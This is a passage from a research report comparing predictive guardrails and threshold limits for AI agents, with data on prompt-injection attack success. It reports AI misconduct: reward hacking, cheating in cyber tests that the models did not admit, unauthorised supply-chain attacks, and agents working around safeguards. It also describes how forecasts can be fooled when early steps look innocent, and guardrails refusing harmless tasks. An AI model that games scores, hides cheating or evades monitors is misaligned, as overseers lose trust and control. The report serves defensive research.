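Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift's simulated runs and tested it on others from the same collection. It intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs, on average 3.63 steps ahead, and flagged 3.7 per cent of safe runs. TRACES, another monitor that tracks risk over a whole run, caught the same share of unsafe runs but flagged 33.3 per cent of safe ones.

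The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. If so, 96.3 per cent is 26 of 27, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 82 to 99 per cent.

DreamGuard's warnings also came earlier than its training would suggest, an average of 3.63 steps before the hazard. A step counts as risky in training only if a hazard follows within three steps, so many alarms came at steps whose target was zero. DreamGuard reads the user's instruction, so its network may have learned to recognise the type of task, which largely determined the outcome in SafetyDrift's data.

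The paper's example of accumulating risk looks more like a sudden jump than a gradual rise. An agent was asked to update a vulnerable software package. Its risk score rose to 0.34, fell below 0.01, then reached 0.92 when the agent tried to contact PyPI, the public index of Python packages. DreamGuard intervened at the hazardous step, not before it. The step may not have been harmful, since an agent updating a Python package has good reason to consult PyPI. The hazard label came from SafetyDrift, whose rules can count a harmless network request as a violation.

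ASSE-Security provides a better test of whether prediction helps, using cases of data leaks, stolen credentials, unauthorised access and prompt injection. When DreamGuard scored the current summary instead of the predicted one, the share of unsafe runs it caught fell only from 77.2 to 76.1 per cent, but its false positive rate rose from 9.8 to 25.4 per cent. In this test, predicting one step ahead mainly reduced false positives.

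### The online test

In the online test, DreamGuard checked a working agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, before each tool call. The 100 cases came from ASSE-Security and used imitation tools.

| Guardrail | Unsafe cases that ended safely (of 48) | Harmless tasks completed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| TRACES | 27 | 47 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

With DreamGuard, 35 of the 48 unsafe cases (72.92 per cent) ended safely, and the agent completed 90.38 per cent of the harmless tasks, only two fewer than without it. Nine of the unsafe cases would have ended safely anyway, so DreamGuard prevented about 26 of the other 39, or two-thirds. Three more cases ended safely with DreamGuard than with TS-Guard, a model trained to check individual tool calls.

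Most of DreamGuard's fall from 96.3 per cent on recorded runs to 72.92 per cent online comes from the change of benchmark rather than the move to live agents. DreamGuard caught only 77.2 per cent of unsafe runs in recordings from ASSE-Security, the benchmark used online, which accounts for 19 of the 23 points. The remaining four are well within the uncertainty of the online test, which had 48 unsafe cases and a 95 per cent interval of about 59 to 83 per cent.

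Changing the benchmark reduced early warning even more. On recorded ASSE-Security runs, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step only 34.8 per cent of the time. Many of those hazards arise from a single action, such as an injected command, so there may be few signs of them beforehand. The 96.3 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much notice an operator would get in other kinds of work.

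### Forecasts of a phone screen

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate mobile phones. It first rejects openly malicious requests. Then, before each tap or swipe, it describes in writing the screen that would follow and labels the action safe or unsafe. It does not generate an image of the screen, because a description such as "the payment page opens" is enough to judge whether the action is safe. Each check takes about 1.65 seconds, and an unsafe label ends the task.

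Yu and colleagues report a combined cost for completing risky tasks and refusing harmless ones. With the heaviest penalty for risky tasks, SeerGuard reduced this cost from 0.347 to 0.135 for an agent running on Qwen3-VL. The combined scores hide how much useful work was lost, but the published values at different weights make it possible to calculate the underlying rates:

| Agent | Risky tasks completed, without → with SeerGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without → with SeerGuard |
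|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% |

SeerGuard prevented roughly two-thirds of the risky completions for each agent. The two stronger agents also lost more than a quarter of their useful work, partly because SeerGuard's only response was to refuse.

### Replacing a risky action with a safe one

Refusal can itself be dangerous, since a car that stops steering will still hit the obstacle ahead. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore pair a monitor with a fallback policy, which supplies another action when the agent's own is too risky. The method comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. Their guardrail, ReGuard, estimates how close the system will come to failure even if the fallback does its best from now on:

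V(z) = max over policies (min over future times ℓ(s_t))

Here z is the guardrail's summary of the situation, s_t is the true state at time t, and ℓ is the distance from failure, such as the gap between a car and the nearest obstacle. If V is negative, no policy can avoid a failure. ReGuard makes the same estimate for each proposed action and allows the action if the result is positive. Otherwise, the fallback chooses the action that keeps the system furthest from failure.

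One of the shopping tests shows why the guardrail has to look ahead. A cart held seven items costing $469.89, the budget was $50, and the agent could remove five items before checkout. An unprotected agent removed the $68.50 item and then the $23.95 one, and could still have succeeded. Its third removal, of the $14.47 item, looked harmless on its own but made failure certain, because the cheapest pair it could then end with cost $50.99. ReGuard removed a different set of items and finished at $40.94.

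ReGuard learns from simulated outcomes instead of labels on single actions. In simulated driving, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent, while GPT-4o in the same role succeeded in 31.7 per cent. In shopping, ReGuard and GPT-4o both stayed within budget for seven of eight starting carts. However, ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. In driving, it identified only 56 per cent of the actions after which its fallback would fail to keep the car safe.

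The method needs a simulator that reliably reports failures and a safety rule fixed in advance. Both are easier to provide for avoiding obstacles or staying within a budget than for operating a company's servers. For the feedback agent, the simulator would have to detect a leak of customer data, and the fallback might be to send the summary without its attachment.

### How the forecasts fail

World models are often wrong about what happens next. SeerGuard's world model correctly answered 76.2 per cent of yes-or-no questions about the next phone screen. People answered 83.2 per cent correctly, and guessing would get about half right. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, warns that errors grow when each prediction builds on the last. If every step had an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, a five-step forecast would be entirely right only 59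 per cent of the time.

SafePred avoids such chains by making a single long-term forecast, but Chen and colleagues do not report how often these forecasts come true. Blocking an action also prevents anyone from checking the forecast. In one case, SafePred predicted that an agent would type the word "password" when the computer asked for the administrator's password, so it blocked the command that would have triggered the request.

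Even with an accurate forecast, a safeguard must correctly judge whether the predicted outcome is risky. Yu and colleagues compared two models built on Qwen3-VL, one trained only to predict phone screens and the other also trained on safety. The prediction-only model caught 51.0 per cent of unsafe runs, fewer than Qwen3-VL itself, while the safety-trained model caught 79.4 per cent. The safety-trained model's published precision implies that it also flagged about 40 per cent of safe runs.

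Unfamiliar software makes both prediction and judgement harder. When researchers tested DreamGuard on other benchmarks using the alarm thresholds from its SafetyDrift training, its false positive rate rose from 3.7 per cent to 9.8 per cent on ASSE-Security, 13.6 per cent on ASB and 29.4 per cent on AgentDojo. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating it with data from each new setting. A company would therefore still need recorded runs, but it would not need to write predicates.

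Attackers can manipulate what the world model reads. A web page that falsely claims a folder contains only temporary files may mislead both the agent and its guardrail. SafePred also reads the agent's reasoning. Anthropic withholds such reasoning from auto mode's classifier because it can be persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that SafePred failed mainly by misreading hostile text on the screen, especially when the safety policy was unclear.

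One false observation might also affect a recurrent model's later steps. Parmar tested this in a small, untrained network. Altering one observation disturbed the network's next state 2.26 times as much as it disturbed a network without memory, but the effect had almost vanished by the fifth step. In a variant closer to DreamGuard's design, the ratio was 0.65. These results are weak evidence about trained guardrails in either direction.

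When a model writes training labels, its mistakes can pass to the model trained on them. For SeerGuard, a language model wrote safe and unsafe examples for 100 phone apps. In one unsafe example shown in the paper, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, and the label treats tapping the checkout button as an unauthorised payment. A guardrail trained on many such labels would learn to refuse purchases that users had requested, which may help explain why SeerGuard stopped some harmless tasks.

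SafePred-8B, a smaller version of SafePred's world model, was trained on about 1,400 predictions that larger models had made on OS-Harm. Chen and colleagues then tested it on the same benchmark, which gave it an advantage. Its agent complied in 94 per cent of tasks and completed 23 per cent. Even so, this was no better overall than the result with the general safety warning, and the unprotected agent completed about as many tasks.

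### Re-testing SafePred

Lin and colleagues' comparison is the closest to an outside replication of SafePred, and its results were much worse than the original ones. On recorded ASSE-Security runs, SafePred flagged 30.8 per cent of the safe runs but only 14.7 per cent of the unsafe ones. Online, it increased the unsafe cases that ended safely from 9 to 20 of 48, but reduced the harmless tasks completed from 49 to 35 of 52.

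The re-test was not fully independent. Lin and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and both teams include researchers from Zhejiang University. The conditions also differed. Chen and colleagues designed SafePred for computer screens and gave it policies taken from the papers that introduced each benchmark. The re-test used tool calls, and Lin and colleagues do not describe the policies they supplied. If those policies did not suit the new cases, SafePred could have predicted the consequences correctly and still misjudged which ones were harmful.

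## Predictive monitoring and threshold responses compared

Both approaches use a threshold: threshold responses apply it to a measurement, and predictive monitoring applies it to a forecast. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), for example, the forecast is the probability that a chosen pattern will appear now or within the next k steps. Someone still has to decide how high that probability may go, so the problems of cost, calibration and rare harms also apply to forecasts.

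### One run under three limits

The table follows the feedback agent through its four steps. The risk scores are the invented ones from the earlier cumulative-sum example, and the forecasts are also invented. Each forecast is the estimated chance that customer records will leave the company before the run ends. The monitor updates all three figures before each action runs, and bold type marks an alarm.

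| Proposed step | Step score (limit 0.7) | Cumulative total (limit 0.5) | Forecast of a leak (limit 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up customer records | 0.2 | 0 | 10% |
| Read customers' emails | 0.4 | 0.1 | 35% |
| Save the material to a file | 0.5 | 0.3 | **60%** |
| Send the summary by email | 0.6 | **0.6** | **90%** |

As in the earlier example, the single-step limit never fires and the cumulative limit fires at step four, in time to hold the email and remove the raw data. The forecast fires at step three, so the harness could remove names and contact details before the file exists.

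If the monitor reads the log only after each action has run, the cumulative alarm comes after the email has been sent, but the forecast still comes one step earlier. Forecasting is therefore most valuable where the harness cannot check an action before it runs.

Stopping a run at step three instead of step four leaves the reviewer with no email to check for customer records. If the 60 per cent forecast is accurate, four in ten of the runs stopped at step three would have ended harmlessly.

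Whether to stop early depends on how reliably the final check stops leaks. Suppose again that a leak costs $50,000 and a needless shutdown $2,000. Shutting down at step three wastes 0.4 × $2,000, or $800, on average. Waiting costs an average of 0.6 × (1 − s) × $50,000, where s is the share of leaks that the final check stops. Waiting is cheaper only if s is above about 97 per cent, ignoring the final check's false alarms.

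### The timing condition

A warning helps only if there is a safe alternative action and enough time to take it. The time between the step that first reveals the danger and the harm itself must exceed the time needed to detect the danger and react.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a version of this condition for agents in finance. In their model, an agent's risk, such as a trading agent's level of borrowing, drifts towards a limit while also fluctuating at random. A first-passage time is the moment when a quantity like this first touches a boundary. The monitor can keep up if

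E[D] + τ_react < T_esc, where T_esc = g₀ / ν

Here E[D] is the average time from the start of the drift to the alarm, and τ_react is the time from the alarm until the intervention takes effect. The escape time, T_esc, is the starting distance from the limit, g₀, divided by the drift speed, ν.

Random fluctuations can carry the agent over the limit sooner. If the drift continues unchecked for a time w, the chance of reaching the limit is

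q(w) = Φ((νw − g₀) / (s√w)) + exp(2νg₀ / s²) × Φ((−νw − g₀) / (s√w))

where s is now the size of the fluctuations and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The first term is the chance that the agent is over the limit at time w. The second adds the cases in which it crossed the limit and came back. When w equals the escape time, the first term is already one half, so a monitor that only just meets the condition would fail more often than not.

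In the paper's example, a monitor reads a trading agent's risk every 0.1 seconds and needs about 35 readings to detect a violation. Detection and reaction take 3.55 seconds, well within the escape time of 20 seconds. With a reading every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes. By the same formula, even a reading every 0.6 seconds would be too slow.

The harness can pause an agent that works through tools, which is an advantage over a market position. The automatic pause has to come before the harm, but a person can then take an hour to review it. Dhodapkar and Pishori's SafetyDrift typically gave three or four steps of warning. If each step took ten seconds, the warning would last 30 to 40 seconds, which is ample for an automatic pause but too short for most people to answer a message. Pausing the agent does not stop anything that continues without it, such as a program it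 has already started.

An agent warned against an action needs a safe alternative to finish its task. ProbGuard's warnings apparently left more than a third of its household tasks harmless but unfinished. The feedback agent could produce a summary without the records. A database move is risky to interrupt, so the warning would have to come before the move begins.

### Harms left to prevention

Some actions do permanent harm the moment they run. Nagaraj and Lee give the examples of a wire transfer and a command that overwrites a project's shared history. They model such acts as sudden events with no duration, which occur at an average rate Λ. The chance of at least one during a period T is

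1 − e^(−ΛT)

If the agent takes the action at a hypothetical rate of once per 10,000 hours, the chance that it does so within 1,000 hours is 9.5 per cent, however many monitors the company runs. In this model, only removing the agent's ability to take the action lowers the rate. The paper cites trading desks, which enforce hard limits before an order leaves the firm because nobody can undo a completed trade.

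The result depends on the paper's stated assumption that nothing a monitor does during the run affects the rate of these events. This excludes cases where forecasts are useful. If earlier steps reveal that a leak is coming, pausing the feedback agent at step three makes the email less likely. The result applies to acts that come without warning, such as one destructive command in an otherwise normal session.

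Nagaraj and Lee also count a confirmation step, or a delay before an act becomes final, as prevention. A harness that holds every email for checking meets that definition. Their argument therefore counts against relying on monitors that only watch, not against checks made before an action runs. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers are illustrations rather than measurements of real agents.

### JANUS and early prediction

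In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard called VANGUARD to forecast what an agent will do. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and gave it two tasks. In the first, it reads the user's instruction and part of the agent's run, then writes a short summary of what is likely to happen next. In the second, it reads the same material plus its summary and labels the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe.

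During training, the model writes eight summaries for each partial run and makes eight judgements from each summary. Half of a summary's reward depends on how closely it matches what happened next, and half on how good the resulting judgements are, so an accurate summary that leaves out the dangerous detail gets a lower reward. The 75,180 training examples came from simulated runs, and GPT-5.5 wrote the labels.

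Xiong and colleagues then limited how much of each run the guard could see. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on three benchmarks. For LPS-Bench, "attacks" also includes harms that arise from the agent's own poor planning.

| Share of the run seen | AgentDojo | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.166 | 0.288 | 0.842 | 0.432 |
| 25% | 0.141 | 0.200 | 0.498 | 0.280 |
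| 50% | 0.072 | 0.173 | 0.279 | 0.175 |
| 75% | 0.062 | 0.150 | 0.151 | 0.121 |
| 100% | 0.054 | 0.088 | 0.075 | 0.072 |

Early prediction gives partial protection. Using only the first quarter of a run, VANGUARD achieved about two-fifths of the reduction it did with the full run. On AgentDojo, it achieved little at that point, perhaps because the agent often had not yet read the hidden instruction.

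In the last row, the guard has no restriction and checks every action just before it runs, including the harmful one, so the result does not show long-range forecasting. The fall from 0.280 to 0.072 therefore measures the value of the later evidence, which a company relying on an early forecast alone would lose.

VANGUARD was not always the best early predictor. When the monitors saw only the first quarter of each run on LPS-Bench, 33.2% of attacks succeeded against Qwen3Guard, a general safety model, and 49.8% succeeded against VANGUARD. Qwen3Guard may simply have blocked more runs, including harmless ones. Xiong and colleagues report no results for harmless tasks on that benchmark, so this can't be ruled out.

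The best evidence that forecasting itself helps comes from tests of VANGUARD with parts of the method removed. The average success rate rose from 0.072 to 0.123 when the finished guard judged runs without first writing a summary, and to 0.149 when the researchers left forecasting out of training. Giving the guard a summary of the real future lowered the rate only to 0.052, so most of the remaining errors seem to be errors of judgement. The researchers trained and tested each version once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

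VANGUARD blocks an action only when its label is "unsafe" and lets "potentially unsafe" runs continue. With this setting, the agent completed 68.0 per cent of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, the same as with no guard.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests prediction without any intervention. Many of its 1,000 short runs end in an unethical act, but the model receives only the harmless-looking steps before it. The benchmark uses the F1 score, which combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of alarms that are correct. People scored 0.907 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.815, while three specialised guard models scored between 0.18 and 0.26. Flagging every run would score about 0.67, so the guard models must have missed most of the bad runs. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers removed annotators who did very badly.

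When only 8 per cent of runs were bad, no model in the test met both of the researchers' requirements, which were to miss at most 25 per cent of bad runs and to be correct in at least 70 per cent of alarms. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31 per cent of the bad runs. Google's Gemma3-27B missed only 14 per cent, but about two-thirds of its alarms would have been false.

Risky runs are harder to judge from partial evidence, even after the first risky action. In HINTBench, Wang and colleagues cut risky runs off just after that action. The best model's score fell from about 80 out of 100 on whole runs to 64 on the shortened ones, though the mix of safe and risky cases also changed.

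### Forecasts and anomaly scores on the same runs

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly comparing forecasts with limits on unusual behaviour. Their monitor estimates the chance that a run will fail within a chosen number of steps. They compared it with three anomaly detectors, which measure how far a run departs from normal, and with an older forecasting method. They set every alarm limit to allow false alarms on about 10 per cent of successful runs.

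PrefixGuard warned much earlier than the other methods. Its average lead on the four benchmarks was between 0.15 and 0.39, apparently as a fraction of the run, compared with 0.03 to 0.12 for the others. It did not always catch more failed runs, with a catch rate between 56 and 93 per cent depending on the benchmark. One simple anomaly detector caught at least 81 per cent on three of the four, but usually just before the run ended.

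Forecasting alone cannot fully explain PrefixGuard's advantage, because the older forecasting method also warned late. Huang and colleagues attribute it to learning from the full record of each step and from how runs ended. Looking further ahead gave earlier warnings but sometimes caught fewer failures, because early steps give weaker clues.

The study predicts failed tasks, but a successful task can still be unsafe. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful customer-service runs against five rules and found that 21 had broken at least one. A monitor trained only on success and failure would learn to treat those runs as good. The prediction study also never stopped an agent, so it doesn't show how much harm the earlier warnings would have prevented.

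### Practical differences

| | Limits on observed behaviour | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | None for a budget; safe runs for an anomaly score | Usually recorded runs with known outcomes, from 30 for a ProbGuard chain to 75,180 examples for VANGUARD |
| Cost per step | Very low for a count; higher if a model supplies the score | From a table lookup to two answers from a language model |
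| Explanation | The measurement and the limit | A path through states, or a written prediction |
| Typical false alarm | Unusual but harmless work | A run that would have ended safely |
| New model or task | Budgets may carry over; baselines need recalibrating | Usually needs new runs or recalibration |
| An agent that adapts | Keeps each measurement under its limit | Makes its early steps look routine |

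A forecast is harder than a threshold breach to explain to the person whose work it interrupts. Anyone can check that an agent has read more than 100 customer records, but a 60 per cent chance of a leak is harder to verify because the leak has not happened and never will if the intervention works. Huang and colleagues partly address this by converting their monitor into a diagram with an average of 5 to 32 states, depending on the benchmark. The diagram kept about 91 per cent of the original monitor's performance at ranking risky moments. In one failed phone-support run, they used it to trace the alarm to repeated repairs that never changed the phone's network setting.

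A budget still caps the loss if an agent adapts by staying just under it, but a forecast provides no cap once an agent learns to fool it. *PreAct-Bench* found that models did worse when the individual steps looked more innocent, which suggests that disguising early steps would help an agent fool a forecast.

Neither approach can use information that nobody collects. Nagaraj and Lee imagine monitors that count a coding agent's destructive operations without recording their targets. If the agent carried out the same number of operations on the main version of the project instead of a scratch copy, these monitors could not detect the difference, however many were used.

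### Where each approach fits

Fixed limits suit single irreversible acts. Sending money, deleting a backup or granting administrative access can do all its damage in one step, and the harness can recognise many such acts from the tool and its arguments. A forecast adds little if a person must always approve the act. Forecasts can also be wrong, and missing one of these acts may be enough to allow serious damage.

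Threshold responses also suit harm that an operator can count. Spending and the number of records read build up over many steps, but a running total measures them exactly. Predicting that an agent will exceed its $20 budget might avoid some wasted work, though the budget already prevents the overspending.

Forecasts are more useful when harm builds up in a way that no single count captures, as in the feedback agent's leak. Xiong and colleagues describe an agent that sets up lighting software for a video game and later plans to update the computer's graphics driver for a different task. The update is normal, but it would break the earlier work. A guard could anticipate this only by connecting the two tasks. The example is an illustration, not a measured result.

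### Combining the two

A combined design would keep fixed limits on the most serious actions and use the forecast to decide how closely to check everything else. When the forecast for the feedback agent passes 50 per cent, the harness could let the agent continue but require a person to approve its email. The person would judge the actual message, and a false alarm would briefly delay the run instead of ending it. DreamGuard's separate limits for immediate and accumulated risk already work partly this way.

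Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs would leak records, and the forecast flags 18 of them along with 98 harmless runs. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the leaks they see would stop about 16 by reading the 116 flagged emails. Reading all 1,000 would stop 18 if the reviewer stayed equally accurate throughout. A fixed rule against sending customer data could catch some of the leaks that the forecast misses.

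The benefit shrinks if both checks make the same mistakes. Nagaraj and Lee show that when N monitors have equally noisy readings, the variance of their average is

σ² × (r + (1 − r) / N)

where σ² is the variance of one monitor's error and r is the correlation between any two monitors' errors. With r at 0.8, averaging five monitors reduces the variance by only 16 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if their errors were independent. A forecast and a fixed limit that read the same incomplete log may therefore add little to each other. One of them should use separate evidence, such as the network filter's record of where data went.

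Predictive monitors and threshold responses should both receive the agent's attempted actions as well as its completed ones. If the harness blocks three uploads but logs only successful actions, a forecast based on that log would understate the run's risk.

### Claims without a direct test

None of these studies tested a fixed limit, a cumulative limit and a forecast on the same live agents, with the same information and false-alarm rate for each method. SafetyDrift was compared with methods that had no record of how often each type of task had gone wrong. VANGUARD was compared with models that had different training, and PrefixGuard only scored finished runs.

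An early alarm has also not been proven to prevent more harm than a good check immediately before the action. A fair test would give one group of agents only the final check and another group the same check plus a forecast, then compare leaks, unfinished tasks and hours of review. The savings from the combined design above were calculated from invented rates, and real reviewers might trust an unflagged email too much.

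There is even less evidence on adaptation. The attacks in AgentLAB change during a conversation, but Xiong and colleagues do not report a test in which the attacker knew how VANGUARD makes its forecasts. An agent that works around one safeguard after another, as OpenAI's long-running model did, would be a harder test than any of the recorded runs.

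## Whether safeguards matter more than capability

People often argue that an AI agent's safety depends more on the safeguards around it than on how capable its model is. A tester can check this by improving the safeguards while keeping the same model and, separately, substituting a more capable model while keeping the original safeguards.

Let h(m, s) be the rate of harm when model m works under safeguards s. Take an ordinary model m₁, a better model m₂, weak safeguards s₁ (which may mean none) and stronger safeguards s₂. Changing the safeguards reduces harm more than changing the model if

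h(m₁, s₁) − h(m₁, s₂) > h(m₁, s₁) − h(m₂, s₁)

The first term is the same on both sides, so the condition becomes

h(m₁, s₂) < h(m₂, s₁)

The ordinary model with strong safeguards must do less harm than the better model with weak ones, where "better" means less harmful in the test. A more capable model may or may not be better in that sense.

### Four models under three sets of safeguards

Anthropic ran a test close to this one on four of its models, all released in 2025. Each model worked as a browser agent while an automated attacker tried to take control of it through the pages it read. The attacker adapted to the model and had 100 attempts in each environment. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

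| Model | No safeguards | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The claim that safeguards matter more than capability holds for the improved safeguards but not for the older ones. With the improved safeguards, 2.0 per cent of attacks on Sonnet 4 succeeded, compared with 8.0 per cent on Opus 4.5 without any. With the older safeguards, 10.7 per cent of attacks on Sonnet 4 succeeded, so a company would have done better to switch to Opus 4.5 and use no safeguards.

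The improved safeguards let through 14 to 20 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, whichever model they protected. This is roughly what the expected-harm formula predicts if p (the chance of a harmful action) and q (the chance that nothing stops it) are independent, in which case the gains from changing the model and improving the safeguards multiply. Replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 cut the success rate by a factor of 1.7, the improved safeguards cut Opus 4.5's rate by a factor of 5.7, and both changes together cut it about tenfold, from 13.8 to 1.4 per cent.

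Capability does not explain how the models ranked. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, but resisted the attacks no better. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the four, did slightly better than both.

Anthropic built the models, the safeguards and the attacker, so an outside attacker might find weaknesses that this one missed. The comparison covers only one company's models from a single year. Switching between similar models brings little improvement, which makes the safeguards look more important.

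### The same test in other studies

We can apply the same test to four comparisons from earlier sections. Each row below compares the more vulnerable model, with a safeguard, to the less vulnerable model without it.

| Test | Vulnerable model, with safeguard | Better model, without safeguard | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, Progent on AgentDojo | GPT-4o: 1.0% | Claude Sonnet 4: 6.8% | Yes |
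| Yu and colleagues, SeerGuard on risky phone tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 16% | GPT-5.1: 37% | Yes |
| Trajectory Labs, OpenAI's automatic reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol: 5.83% | Anthropic's latest models: 0.09% | No |

The fourth comparison, on overeager actions, fits the table poorly because the harnesses differed in more than their safeguards. In Qu and colleagues' tests, changing the harness around Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved its rate of overstepping by almost 27 percentage points, while changing the model inside OpenHands moved the rate by about 4 points.

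Trajectory Labs' result supports the opposite conclusion because the two developers' models differed so much in how well they resisted attacks on their own. OpenAI's reviewer stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but almost no attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded even without a reviewer.

Differences are wider across the whole market. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, launched a public tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers given 15 tries compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 per cent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

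A safeguard would have to stop nearly 98 per cent of the successful attacks on Nemotron to bring it level with Argon. Anthropic's improved safeguards stopped 80 to 86 per cent in the browser test. For a company choosing among all the models on sale, the model could easily matter more than the safeguards, at least for prompt injection.

### Where the agent works and how long the attacker tries

The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on what it is operating. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempted attacks succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model controlled a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards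 and 57.1 per cent with them.

In this case, the type of access mattered more than the safeguards. A company that gave the agent a coding tool instead of control of the screen would have reduced its risk more than one that kept screen control and added Anthropic's protections. Limiting access in this way is also a safeguard, because it applies the principle of least privilege.

Attacks are also more likely to succeed when repeated. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in an earlier Gray Swan test, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. Ten attempts raised this to 33.6 per cent and a hundred to 63 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, the figures would be 38 and 99 per cent. Attacks therefore seem to fail in some situations almost regardless of the number of attempts, but succeed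 early in others. A single-attempt score doesn't show this difference, and an attacker can look for the situations where attacks succeed.

By July 2026 the models had improved. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes a newer Gray Swan test with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, 5.5 per cent against its predecessor Opus 4.8 and 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

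The same card includes a browser test with and without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 3.7 per cent against Opus 5 alone, and no successes in 129 scenarios with auto mode on. The second result is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.3 per cent of scenarios. Sonnet 5, a less capable model, had a rate of 0.93 per cent without safeguards, so it was safer than Opus 5 alone on this test.

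Few developers publish enough to extend these comparisons. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for four developers' models in the first half of 2026. Anthropic gave prompt injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, which link a model to other services, and used known attacks. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta published results for one benchmark. Most of the evidence comparing models with and without safeguards therefore comes from Anthropic, which sells both the models and the safeguards.

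### What greater capability does not provide

Swapping models changes both an agent's capability and its tendency to stay within its authority. A few results help separate the two.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports on simulations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs with its cyber classifiers off, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

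By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says that in the company's own tests, the model broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings could be correct, because AISI looked for a rare and serious kind of misconduct in situations that invited it, and a model can improve on average while getting worse in such cases. A company that relied on the average would not have predicted AISI's result.

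Gray Swan's tracker also measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 per cent of tests, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Gaps this large between recent models are hard to explain by differences in capability, and an agent has to be fairly capable to find such a flaw at all.

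AISI looked for similar conduct, which it calls cheating, in its own cyber tests. Every model it examined tried to cheat. AISI adds that the models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. A monitor that relied on admissions or written reasoning would miss some cases.

One training result comes close to holding capability fixed. OpenAI trained its models against attacks generated by another model. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no change from this training in capability scores or in refusals of legitimate requests. Resistance to attack can therefore improve while capability stays level, and a developer who trains only for capability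 has no reason to expect better resistance.

The result also shows how much a safety score depends on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 per cent of direct injections from OpenAI's attacker, but its failure rate on the Gray Swan test was 20.0 per cent. The tests used different kinds of attack, and Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts.

### Recognising a risky action

A model used as a guardrail has to recognise danger in actions it did not propose. In 2025, the leading models did this badly. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,939 actions on 193 real websites, and trained annotators labelled each one safe, low-risk or high-risk. High-risk actions, such as deleting an account or sending an email, have serious or irreversible effects. A model received the page and the proposed action, and had to choose the label.

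The researchers report that leading models caught fewer than 60 per cent of the high-risk actions. One exception in their detailed results is GPT-4o-mini, a small model that caught 64 to 80 per cent in one version of the test. But it recognised at most 22 per cent of the low-risk actions, so it would have given users many needless warnings, and its overall accuracy was between 40 and 58 per cent.

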